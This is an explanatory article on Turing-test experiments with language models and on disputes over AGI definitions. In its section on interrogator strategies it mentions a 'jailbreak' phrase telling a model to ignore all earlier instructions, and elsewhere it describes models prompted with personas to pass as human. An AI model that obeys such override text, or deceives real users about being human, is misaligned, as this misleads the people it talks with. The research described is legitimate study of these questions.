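# Have language models passed the Turing test and reached AGI? How AI milestones are declared and disputed

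## What the Turing test and AGI are

The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950, and it became the best-known test of machine intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad abilities at about human level, unlike a program that does only one thing well, such as playing chess. Since language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) came into common use, some people have claimed that they pass the test or amount to AGI, and others have denied it. Much of the dispute is about what Turing's test requires and which definition of AGI people are using.

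### Turing's game

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaced it with a game. He thought that answering the question by the ordinary meaning of its words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd.

A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator sends them questions, reads their typewritten answers and then says which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but writing that she is the woman does little good because the man can write the same. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man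 and the woman.

That comparison is the only standard of success in his description of the game. To apply it, one would play the man-woman game many times and count the wrong verdicts, then do the same with the machine. The machine does well if the second count is about as high as the first, so there is no fixed passing score. If interrogators misjudge 40 out of 100 man-woman games, the machine has to cause about 40 wrong verdicts in 100 games too.

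The questions could be about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes half a minute to add 34,957 and 70,764, giving 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later remarks that a machine would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away. He treats doing well in the game as evidence of thinking. But he concedes that a machine might think very differently from a person and so play badly, which means that doing badly wouldn't show that it can't think.

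Turing did not fully specify the test. The machine replaces a man who is pretending to be a woman, but Turing does not say which two options the interrogator now thinks they are choosing between. A few pages later, he makes player B a man. Most later readers have taken the contest to be between a machine and a human of either sex, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes it. In 1952, as Diane Proudfoot recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing proposed another version, in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player who may be a human or a machine. Researchers now call this a two-party test, and they call the version with a human and a machine side by side a three-party test. Turing saw that jurors might answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being wrong.

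*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) takes these changes in who plays the game as a sign that Turing intended a thought experiment in favour of machine intelligence, not a controlled experiment. Turing's paper partly supports this reading. He imagines a reader proposing to try the game straight away, with several interrogators and a tally of their verdicts, and he answers that he is asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then available. But he calls this only the short answer, and elsewhere in the paper he describes the game as a criterion and a test. People who later ran the game as an experiment were taking up a proposal that Turing had described himself, though he attributed it to an imagined questioner.

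### How a forecast became a pass mark

The number that most people associate with the test comes from a later part of the 1950 paper, where Turing states his own beliefs before answering objections. He expected that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He presented this as a conjecture and did not write that a machine that reached this level would have passed the test.

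By the end of the 20th century, Turing's forecast that judges would have no more than a 70% chance of being right had become a rule that a machine must fool them at least 30% of the time. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, reports that in practice the judge in the imitation game seems to be right about 70% of the time, and sets engineers the goal of building a computer that wins at least 30% of the time. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) describes the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, as a prize for making the second half of Turing's forecast come true. It gives the record to a program named Elbot, which had convinced 3 of 12 interrogators. The rule has even been applied to experiments without conversation. In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), visitors to a science event did little better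 than guess when they tried to pick out art criticism written by an AI system, so the system passed what the paper calls "Turing's original benchmark of 30%".

Other papers have questioned the 30% threshold. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) calls it too low, since the aim is a machine that nobody can tell from a human, and *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that Turing set no strict numerical threshold. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, wrote that some versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had met "Turing's criterion" of 30%, but they doubted that 30% was the right figure. A year later, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they preferred 50%, the rate expected if interrogators are only guessing. They kept that standard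 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which reports a three-party experiment and defines the machine's win rate as the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human.

These tests can give different results for the same machine. A machine with a win rate of 35% passes under the 30% rule but fails against chance, because interrogators who are right 65% of the time are evidently doing better than guessing. Nobody can tell whether it passes Turing's own comparison until the same interrogators have also played the man-woman game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly concludes that the percentage and the length of the conversation are adjustable settings, which Turing fixed only for his forecast. Anyone who announces a pass has therefore chosen a percentage and a conversation length.

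### Eugene Goostman

The most public use of the 30% rule was in June 2014, when the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the test. Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at Reading, made the declaration at an event the university organised at the Royal Society in London. A program passed if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute typed conversations. There were thirty judges and five programs, and each judge talked to a program and a human in parallel. Ten of the thirty judges, or 33%, took Goostman for a human. If only nine had, the score would have been exactly 30% and the program would have failed.

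Goostman played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said he chose that age because a 13-year-old can reasonably not know everything. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) noted within days of the competition that critics saw the boy's age as a way to excuse odd replies.

Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, set out the main objections in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He argued that the 30% was Turing's guess about the year 2000 and never a pass mark, that human-level AI would have to survive much longer conversations, and that presenting the program as a foreign teenager bent the rules from the start. Warwick had tried to head off the complaint that other programs had already passed. He said his event had more simultaneous comparisons than any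 before it, unrestricted conversations and an independent adjudicator. These points concern how well the organisers ran the contest and don't answer the objection to the 30% rule.

Goostman was probably not the first program to reach 30%, and it passed only if 30% is the pass mark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program named PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and another, Cleverbot, did better than that in 2011. The encyclopedia criticizes all these trials as too small to show anything about an average interrogator. With ten successes in thirty, for example, the rate in a much larger trial could plausibly lie anywhere between about 17% and 50%.

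### Where the term AGI comes from

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is much newer than the Turing test. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious.

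Gubrud's usage did not catch on, and the term spread from a second source. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. He thought the title "Real AI" was too controversial, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Philosophers already used the obvious alternative, "strong AI", for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He never thought the name was a perfect fit, since no real intelligence is completely general and nobody has a very clear idea what intelligence is.

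OpenAI's Charter gives the most quoted definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the Charter that April. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This is a different condition, because a system could reason better than most people and still be unable to keep an ordinary job for a month. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeated that the company's mission is to see that AGI benefits everyone, but did not define AGI.

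Most definitions are of three kinds, though some mix them, as Gubrud's does. Under an economic definition, such as the Charter's, a system is AGI once it can do most of the work that people are paid for. Definitions based on mental abilities require a system to match people across the range of things human minds do, such as reasoning, remembering and perceiving, whether or not anyone would pay for them. Definitions based on learning measure how quickly, and from how few examples, a system picks up a new skill, and give little weight to what it already knows. Some authors have since attached scores or levels to these ideas.

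### What goes into a declaration

Anyone who declares that a machine has reached a milestone relies on five things, stated or not. The first is a criterion, the condition the system must meet. The second is the system itself, with the instructions, tools and time it had. The third is a human performance to compare it with, and the fourth is a threshold for how close to or how far above that performance is enough. The fifth is the person or body making the declaration. The Goostman announcement included most of these, but the Charter's definition included few of them.

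| | Goostman, 2014 | AGI in the OpenAI Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Passing for a human in typed conversation | Outperforming humans at economically valuable work |
| System and set-up | A chatbot playing a 13-year-old, five minutes per conversation | "Highly autonomous" systems, with no tools or costs specified |
| Human comparison | Humans in parallel conversations, with no score published for them in the announcement | "Humans", without saying which |
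| Threshold | More than 30% of judges | "Most" such work, with no list of jobs or way of counting |
| Who declares | The organisers | Nobody named |

Claims about AGI usually rest on test scores, and a made-up example shows the main terms used in testing. Suppose a retired bus dispatcher writes 200 puzzles. Each one provides a page of a timetable and a list of errands, and the solver must find the earliest time a passenger could be home. The puzzles, with a point for each right answer, form a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. She tries them on fifty neighbours, and their average of 80% becomes her *human baseline*. Fifty fellow dispatchers might have averaged 97%. A language model scores 55% when it is given only the text and has to answer at once. The same model scores 85% when the software around it, called the *harness*, lets it keep notes, run small programs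 and check its answer. Whether the model "beats humans" therefore depends on which harness it had and which humans she tested.

A year later the five best models all score 98% or 99%. This is *saturation*, when a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Some of the remaining errors may be due to misprints in the timetables. She then finds that a neighbour had posted the puzzles and their answers on a web forum, and that the newer models' training data included the forum. This is *contamination*, and a model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. When she changes the street names and departure times, one model drops from 98% to 71%. Jones and Bergen cite a similar worry, that fixed tests reward memorisation, as a reason to return to Turing's game, in which the interrogator can always think of a new question. Even without contamination, a score of 98% would leave her unsure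 whether she had measured planning or only skill with bus timetables. This is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures.

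## The case that language models have passed the Turing test

The main evidence that language models pass the Turing test comes from experiments by Jones and Bergen, who released their first results in March 2025 and published a longer version in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played a character that the researchers had described to it, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

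### Earlier two-party tests

In 2023, players of an online game called Human or Not chatted for two minutes with a stranger, who was either another player or a language model playing a character. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, reports that more than 1.5 million people took part and identified their partner correctly in 68% of games. They were right about 73% of their human partners but only 60% of the bots, according to IFLScience's *Human Or Not*. The bots therefore passed for people in 40% of their games, which is enough under the 30% rule but still some way below the 73% rate for real people.

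A year later, GPT-4 with a persona prompt (instructions to play a particular kind of person) convinced interrogators that it was human in 54% of its two-party conversations. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* presents this as the first robust demonstration of a machine passing a two-party test, though only "on some interpretations". The qualification is sensible because a machine's score in a two-party test depends on how readily interrogators answer "human", and an interrogator who calls everyone human would give every machine a perfect score.

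In a three-party test, the interrogator has to choose which of two witnesses is human, so a general tendency to trust people doesn't help the machine. The interrogator can also compare the machine with a real person rather than an imagined one. In the three-party trials of older language models that Jones and Bergen cite, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

### The three-party experiment

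Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed games played by two groups: 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses and design in advance.

The interrogator had two chat windows on a split screen, one for a human witness and one for a machine, and sent the first message in each. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and each side had to wait for a reply before writing again. After five minutes, or earlier if they wished, the interrogator chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, and got no feedback between rounds.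 The experiment produced 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical interrogator decided after about four exchanges with each witness.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that builds its replies from simple rules. ELIZA served as a check, because interrogators would pick even ELIZA about half the time if they weren't trying or could learn nothing in five minutes.

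GPT-4.5 and Llama each played under two prompts. The plainer prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the instructions given to human players, recent news, and facts that the other players would know, such as the current psychology courses or the pay for the study. The persona prompt included similar background and described an introverted 19-year-old character who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o had only the plainer prompt. The software delayed each machine reply based on the length of the reply and of the message it answered, because instant replies would have revealed which players were machines.

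Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, in which this prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama did best. Results from a trial run can exaggerate how good the winners are, since some will have won by luck. The main experiment avoided this problem by using new games. But its results describe the best combinations the researchers had found, and a typical model with a typical prompt would probably do worse.

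The table gives each machine's win rate.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 111 of 147 games against Prolific workers and 74 of 107 against undergraduates. Overall, it won 185 of 254 games (73%), so interrogators correctly identified the human only 27% of the time, far below the 70% in Turing's prediction.

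Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama met Turing's prediction, since interrogators correctly told them from humans about 64% and 62% of the time, respectively. Neither result would count as a pass under Jones and Bergen's 50% standard. ELIZA and GPT-4o met neither standard.

### Why beating chance is the stronger result

Jones and Bergen's main hypothesis was that interrogators would be unable to tell the models with the persona from people. They tested it by checking whether a model's win rate was so far below 50% that chance was an unlikely explanation. With the persona, neither GPT-4.5's nor Llama's win rate was that low in either group, so both models passed.

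A model can meet this standard simply because the experiment has too few games to detect a difference. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games (42%) against Prolific workers. With so few games, that isn't significantly below 50%, so GPT-4.5 would count as indistinguishable from a human in that group. If it had won at the same rate over 300 games, it would have failed.

ELIZA's low score partly reduces this worry. Interrogators picked it far less often than chance would allow, so they were evidently paying attention, and there were enough games to expose a very weak machine. But telling 45% from 50% is much harder than telling 23% from 50%. Llama with the persona won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, so its true win rate could be anywhere between about 36% and 55%. The evidence for Llama is stronger when the two groups are combined, because a true rate below half is unlikely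 to produce 139 wins in 247 games.

The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is stronger because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. Inattention can't explain this, since guessing pulls a win rate towards 50% and never beyond it. The interrogators who picked the model in 73% of games must have noticed some difference between the witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

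This is puzzling because the test is supposed to show that people can't tell a machine from a human, yet the interrogators apparently noticed a difference. In principle, an interrogator who knew about the error could have picked the less convincing witness every time and been right in 73% of these games. Jones and Bergen accept that a model that does significantly better than people is, in one sense, distinguishable from them. They answer that people also vary in how human they seem to strangers. If two people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the time by being chattier or funnier, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. On this account, interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of what people and machines are like, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than many people did.

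That explanation is plausible, and some of the comments about ELIZA support it. Interrogators who took ELIZA for a person said, for example, that it was sarcastic or that an AI wouldn't be so rude. They had learned to expect chatbots to be polite, and ELIZA's clumsy replies didn't fit. The win rates therefore depend partly on what people expected of AI when they played, and the same model could do better or worse a few years later.

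### The 15-minute replication

For the PNAS version, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with the time limit raised from five minutes to 15, and didn't let interrogators stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The new experiment had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 with the persona prompt had a win rate of 59%, Llama with the same prompt 56%, and ELIZA 17%.

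Neither language model was significantly below chance, so both passed again by the weaker standard. It is less clear whether GPT-5 beat chance. It won 89 of 150 games, and luck alone would produce a result at least that far from 50% with probability 0.023. Correcting for testing more than one hypothesis raises that to 0.05, right at the usual limit, and the paper calls the result only "marginally" significant. If GPT-5 had lost five of the games it won, its win rate would have been 56%, and nobody would have claimed that it beat the human witnesses. The paper's discussion still counts this study as a replication of GPT-4.5's above-chance result, which is too generous.

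The extra time may also have helped the interrogators. Against Prolific workers, Llama had won 65% of its five-minute games and ELIZA 27%, and both did about ten points worse in the 15-minute games. Either drop could be chance, since different people played in the two studies. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% is unlikely to be chance, but it could reflect the change of model, the longer conversations or both. The replication does show that 15 minutes wasn't enough for ordinary interrogators to identify GPT-5 or Llama reliably. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more as a next step.

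GPT-5 is the newest model they tested as a witness. In another experiment from 2026, 17 people and 19 language models held timed group discussions in which every participant also judged the others. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that the models still sometimes passed for people. It also describes unexpected mistakes by the judges and concludes that human writing still has recognisable features, though these don't settle every case. The experiment is too small and too different in design to confirm or contradict the three-party results.

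### What the interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, unlike the interrogator in Turing's sample exchange. In 61% of the five-minute games they asked about topics such as the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. In 19% the interrogator asked whether the witness was human.

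Interrogators rarely used the approaches that worked best. They did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because models learn from text full of people describing what it is like to be in love or feel the wind on their face. They did best when they wrote something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions (for example, by telling it to ignore all earlier instructions). As the paper points out, the people who tried these approaches may have been better at the game anyway, so the results don't prove that the approaches themselves work.

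Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's style of writing (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%), though some had only a gut feeling. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something any AI would know. A model with wide knowledge therefore has to hide much of it to pass as human, as Turing expected a machine to hide its skill at arithmetic. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would rather than by showing how much they knew.

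The undergraduates identified the human more often than the Prolific workers did. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but that probably isn't the main reason, because they also did better with nearly every other kind of question. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or where to eat on campus. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69% of games. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy across the two groups. Jones told the university that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human.

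### Did the prompt pass, or the model?

The most common objection to these results is that the models passed only because the researchers told them whom to imitate. BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* suggests that the result may come from steering a model towards one style of conversation rather than from general intelligence or adaptability. The results partly support this objection. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 36%, and it didn't do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The plainer prompt still told it that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, but didn't describe how.

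Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of instruction. ELIZA follows rules that a person wrote, and a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needs no persona prompt, without changing the conclusion. Turing's paper supports their reply, because he assumed that someone would program the machine to play the game and never required it to work out its own strategy.

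The experiment also contains direct evidence that the prompt alone doesn't explain the results. Llama and GPT-4.5 played with the same persona, a shy 19-year-old, yet GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Llama 56%. Among undergraduates the gap was larger, at 69% against 45%. The model had to turn a general description into suitable answers to questions that nobody had prepared it for, and GPT-4.5 was better at this.

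Jones and Bergen are less convincing when they answer some critics' suspicion that the persona works through superficial tricks, such as slang and casual grammar that people don't expect from a machine. They argue that tricks alone can't win a three-party game, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. But if interrogators judge largely by style, a model told to use slang may well beat a person who writes plainly. Nobody had told the human witnesses which style would convince, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been asked to play an introverted 19-year-old. This weakness mainly affects the claim that GPT-4.5 seemed more human than people. It matters less to the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, since the test compares the machine with people behaving normally.

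The system that passed was GPT-4.5 together with its persona prompt, and that combination can fairly be called a machine. But GPT-4.5 does not pass under every setup. Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but are perhaps less able to work out what that would take. It is also unclear how much depends on the prompt's exact wording. Earlier work by Jones and Bergen suggests that many different prompts do reasonably well, and Jones says it is relatively easy to write one that works, but they agree that this needs more careful study. The title of Jones and Bergen's 2025 preprint said that large language models pass the Turing test. The title of the later PNAS article is more cautious, saying that they pass "a standard three-party Turing test".

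### Language models as interrogators

A language model might be able to identify a machine that people can't. Researchers at Université Paris Cité tested this with seven language models from 2025, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When machines judge humanness* describes how each model asked a hidden witness up to ten questions and then judged whether the witness was human. The witnesses were 20 volunteers and the same seven models. Each model played the witness under two prompts, a short instruction to act human and a detailed persona. According to Inc. Russia, the persona was a 21-year-old runner who played jazz trumpet and was allowed to make typing errors.

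The models questioned a machine in 98 of the 238 tests and detected it in three. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten*, a Hungarian news report, adds that all three detections came from the 49 tests with the short instruction, and that the models recognised the human in 123 of the 140 tests with volunteers. The models were therefore right in 126 of the 238 tests, or 53%. An interrogator who always answered "human" would have been right in 140, or 59%. On average, the models gave machines a 0.88 probability of being human and gave actual people 0.78.

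The result reflects the judges' readiness to say "human" more than how human the witnesses seemed. In a two-party test like this one, that readiness raises every machine's score, and these judges said "human" nearly every time. The detailed persona did remove some clues. Inc. Russia reports that judges caught the three machines because their answers were too neat and structured. With the persona, answers averaged 39 words, almost the same as the volunteers' 38.

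Newer models do much better when they have to choose between two conversations. For *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues, including Jones, gave language models 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute three-party games and asked which witness was human. The people who had played those games were right 55% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%, while the much older GPT-4 scored 48%, about chance. An earlier study, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less accurate at judging transcripts than people who questioned the witnesses themselves. The Paris interrogators may therefore have failed partly because they were older models. However, the newer judges' training may have included text written by the models they were judging, which would have given them an advantage.

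The persona made the judges' task much harder. Opus 4.6 found the human in 96% of pairs when the machine had no persona and in 59% when it did. The figures were 93% and 58% for GPT-5.5, and 69% and 40% for the original human interrogators. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language-model text, was hardly affected by the persona and was right in 89% of all pairs. It did badly only against ELIZA, which isn't a language model and which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time. Turing's game has a human interrogator, so GPTZero's success doesn't cancel the pass, but it does mean that the models were indistinguishable from people only to readers who couldn't see the statistical patterns in their messages.

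## The case that they have not, or that passing shows little

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate has not convinced everyone that language models pass the Turing test. Some critics think Jones and Bergen's test was too easy because the interrogators were ordinary people who talked for five minutes and mostly made small talk. Others wouldn't accept a harder test either, because they think a machine could do well in any conversation without being intelligent. Experiments can show whether a test was too easy, but the second objection rests mainly on four arguments that philosophers and computer scientists published between 1980 and 1995, long before machines could hold a convincing conversation.

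### Turing's game without a time limit

Turing's standard compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, and Jones and Bergen didn't run that comparison. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did, first reported in January 2025. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 185 people played 74 games, half with a machine and a human as witnesses and half with a man and a woman. The interrogator sat alone with two laptops, one for each witness, and could talk for as long as they liked before labelling each laptop with who they thought was at the other end, using a sticky note. The researchers kept computer science and philosophy students out of the machine games, because Turing had said in 1952 that the questioner "should not be expert" about machines.

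The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, a version of GPT-4 from 2023. Interrogators identified it correctly in 36 of 37 games, but they were right in 16 of 37 man-woman games, or 43%. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two results, but the abstract and the statistical analysis both report them as given here.) GPT-4-Turbo caused one wrong verdict, but it needed to cause about 21, as the men did, to meet Turing's standard.

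GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed, but its prompt probably hurt its chances. The prompt called for a Canterbury student who wrote in formal language and made frequent grammatical errors, and it left the model to invent the rest of the personality. The persona that succeeded in San Diego used slang. The prompt also called for a pause before each answer, which a language model can't produce unless the software around it adds the delay. If the software didn't add one, instant replies would have revealed that the student was a machine.

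The model's age can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-4-Turbo fooled 3% of its interrogators in the Canterbury games, while even ELIZA fooled 23% in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Something about the Canterbury games made machines much easier to spot, possibly the prompt, the unlimited time, the quiet room or the interrogators.

Temtsin and colleagues favour time as the explanation. Their interrogators took 14 minutes on average to identify the machine, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. But all four of those verdicts were correct, and the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. GPT-5 and Llama also passed Jones and Bergen's later 15-minute games by the weaker standard. Temtsin and colleagues also suggest that their result may hold for other language models, and that the test may not be worth repeating for several more generations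 of models. This is hard to defend because their text, revised in August 2026, describes the results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Nobody knows how a current model with a good persona would do in the Canterbury set-up, so the obvious next step is to test one.

The man-woman games are the more lasting contribution, and they support Jones and Bergen's case. The Canterbury interrogators did no better than guess when they tried to tell the man from the woman, so Turing's standard was in practice close to the 50% pass mark used in San Diego. This weakens the objection that Turing never mentioned 50%. The men caused wrong verdicts in 57% of their games, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5 with its persona and 59% for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the players and conditions differed, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4.5 would have failed by Turing's own standard.

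Turing expected a test with no limits to be much harder to pass than a five-minute one. In a BBC discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing said it would take at least 100 years, about twice his forecast for five-minute games.

### Judges who read and judges who ask

A much larger project found that interrogators do far better when they can ask their own questions. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers to six tasks from 636 people and 37 AI systems. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges decided whether single answers came from a person or a machine. The judges saw only finished answers and couldn't question anyone. The 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives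 the human judges' results by task. In the last column, which averages the two before it, 50% would mean that judges couldn't tell people and machines apart.

| Task | What the judge saw | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | A description of a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | One word given in response to another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
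| Conversation | A written exchange | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Colour estimation | The main colour named for a picture | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Object detection | Three things named in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Attention prediction | The path of a gaze across a picture | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The machines, many of them old and simple, came close to passing in all six tasks. Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, passed for human in 67% of its conversations with other machines, while judges recognised real conversations between two people only 64% of the time.

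Zhang and colleagues then ran a live test in which judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The judges were right every time, although the software limited some conversations to a single exchange. They were also right every time when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. The model sometimes said it was an AI when a question touched on a forbidden subject, so the researchers tried again with Llama 3 70B and its safeguards switched off. The judges made mistakes in these 188 further trials, but they got better at spotting the machine as the conversations went on. Near-chance scores from people who only read transcripts are therefore weak evidence of how well a machine would do under questioning. GPT-4.5's result is stronger evidence because its interrogators could ask anything, though most of them just chatted.

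### What stricter testers ask for

People who want a harder test would mostly change the time allowed, the interrogators' expertise, their motivation, or how much they share with the witnesses. Temtsin and colleagues recommend allowing about 44 minutes per game, which was enough for nearly all of their own games. Some bets and forecasting questions require two hours. The live games against Llama 3 also support a longer test.

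The evidence on expertise is mixed. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tests to 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. Ordinary judges who practised with feedback did not improve significantly. An expert panel would also depart from Turing's instructions, because his forecast was about an average interrogator. A machine can fool average people while leaving traces that a specialist would notice, so a panel of specialists would be testing whether the machine is detectable at all, which is a stricter test than Turing's.

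Interrogators who earn the same for a right or wrong answer may not try very hard, which is a reason to pay them for correct verdicts. Jones and Bergen's interrogators evidently tried hard enough to reject ELIZA most of the time. *Who are you?* describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which interrogators earned $5 for each correct verdict and impersonators earned $10 for each successful deception. The paid interrogators were right in only 17 of 30 games between people, but they had to tell one friend from another, which is a different skill from spotting a machine.

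The game is mainly meant to test shared background. The interrogator chats with two players, a person they know and an impersonator, and has up to ten minutes to pick the real one. For the machine version, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a personality profile of the paper's lead author, notes on his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and access to ten years of his messages. Before each reply, the software searched the messages for the 50 fragments most relevant to the conversation.

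In each of 10 games, the machine and a friend of the author both tried to pass as the author, and interrogators chose the machine in 7. In 20 games against the author himself, they chose the author in 13. Coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time, so the results don't establish that the machine was better than the friends or worse than the author.

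The conditions also favoured the machine. Interrogators didn't know that one of the players might be an AI, and only 6 of the 20 participants said afterwards that they had suspected it. The rules banned personal questions that would have settled the matter immediately, and kept players to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The real author had to hold two conversations at once. Even so, some friends noticed that the machine overused his favourite emojis, and one was suspicious because it didn't retaliate when he called it incompetent.

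*Who are you?* cites another experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations that failed with a person's acquaintances did much better with strangers. That fits Jones and Bergen's finding that students identified fellow students more often than paid workers identified one another. Strangers with only five minutes are probably the easiest interrogators to fool. GPT-4.5 still passed with student interrogators, so it did more than pass the easiest version of the test, but nobody has shown that it could fool a witness's friends.

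### Block's machine with stored replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even fooling experts and close friends for two hours wouldn't prove that a model was intelligent. People type at a limited speed, so an hour-long conversation can go only a finite number of ways. In principle, programmers could write out every such conversation in which one of the two parties talks sense, and store them all in a machine. After each message from the interrogator, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and type the next line. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers, yet Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

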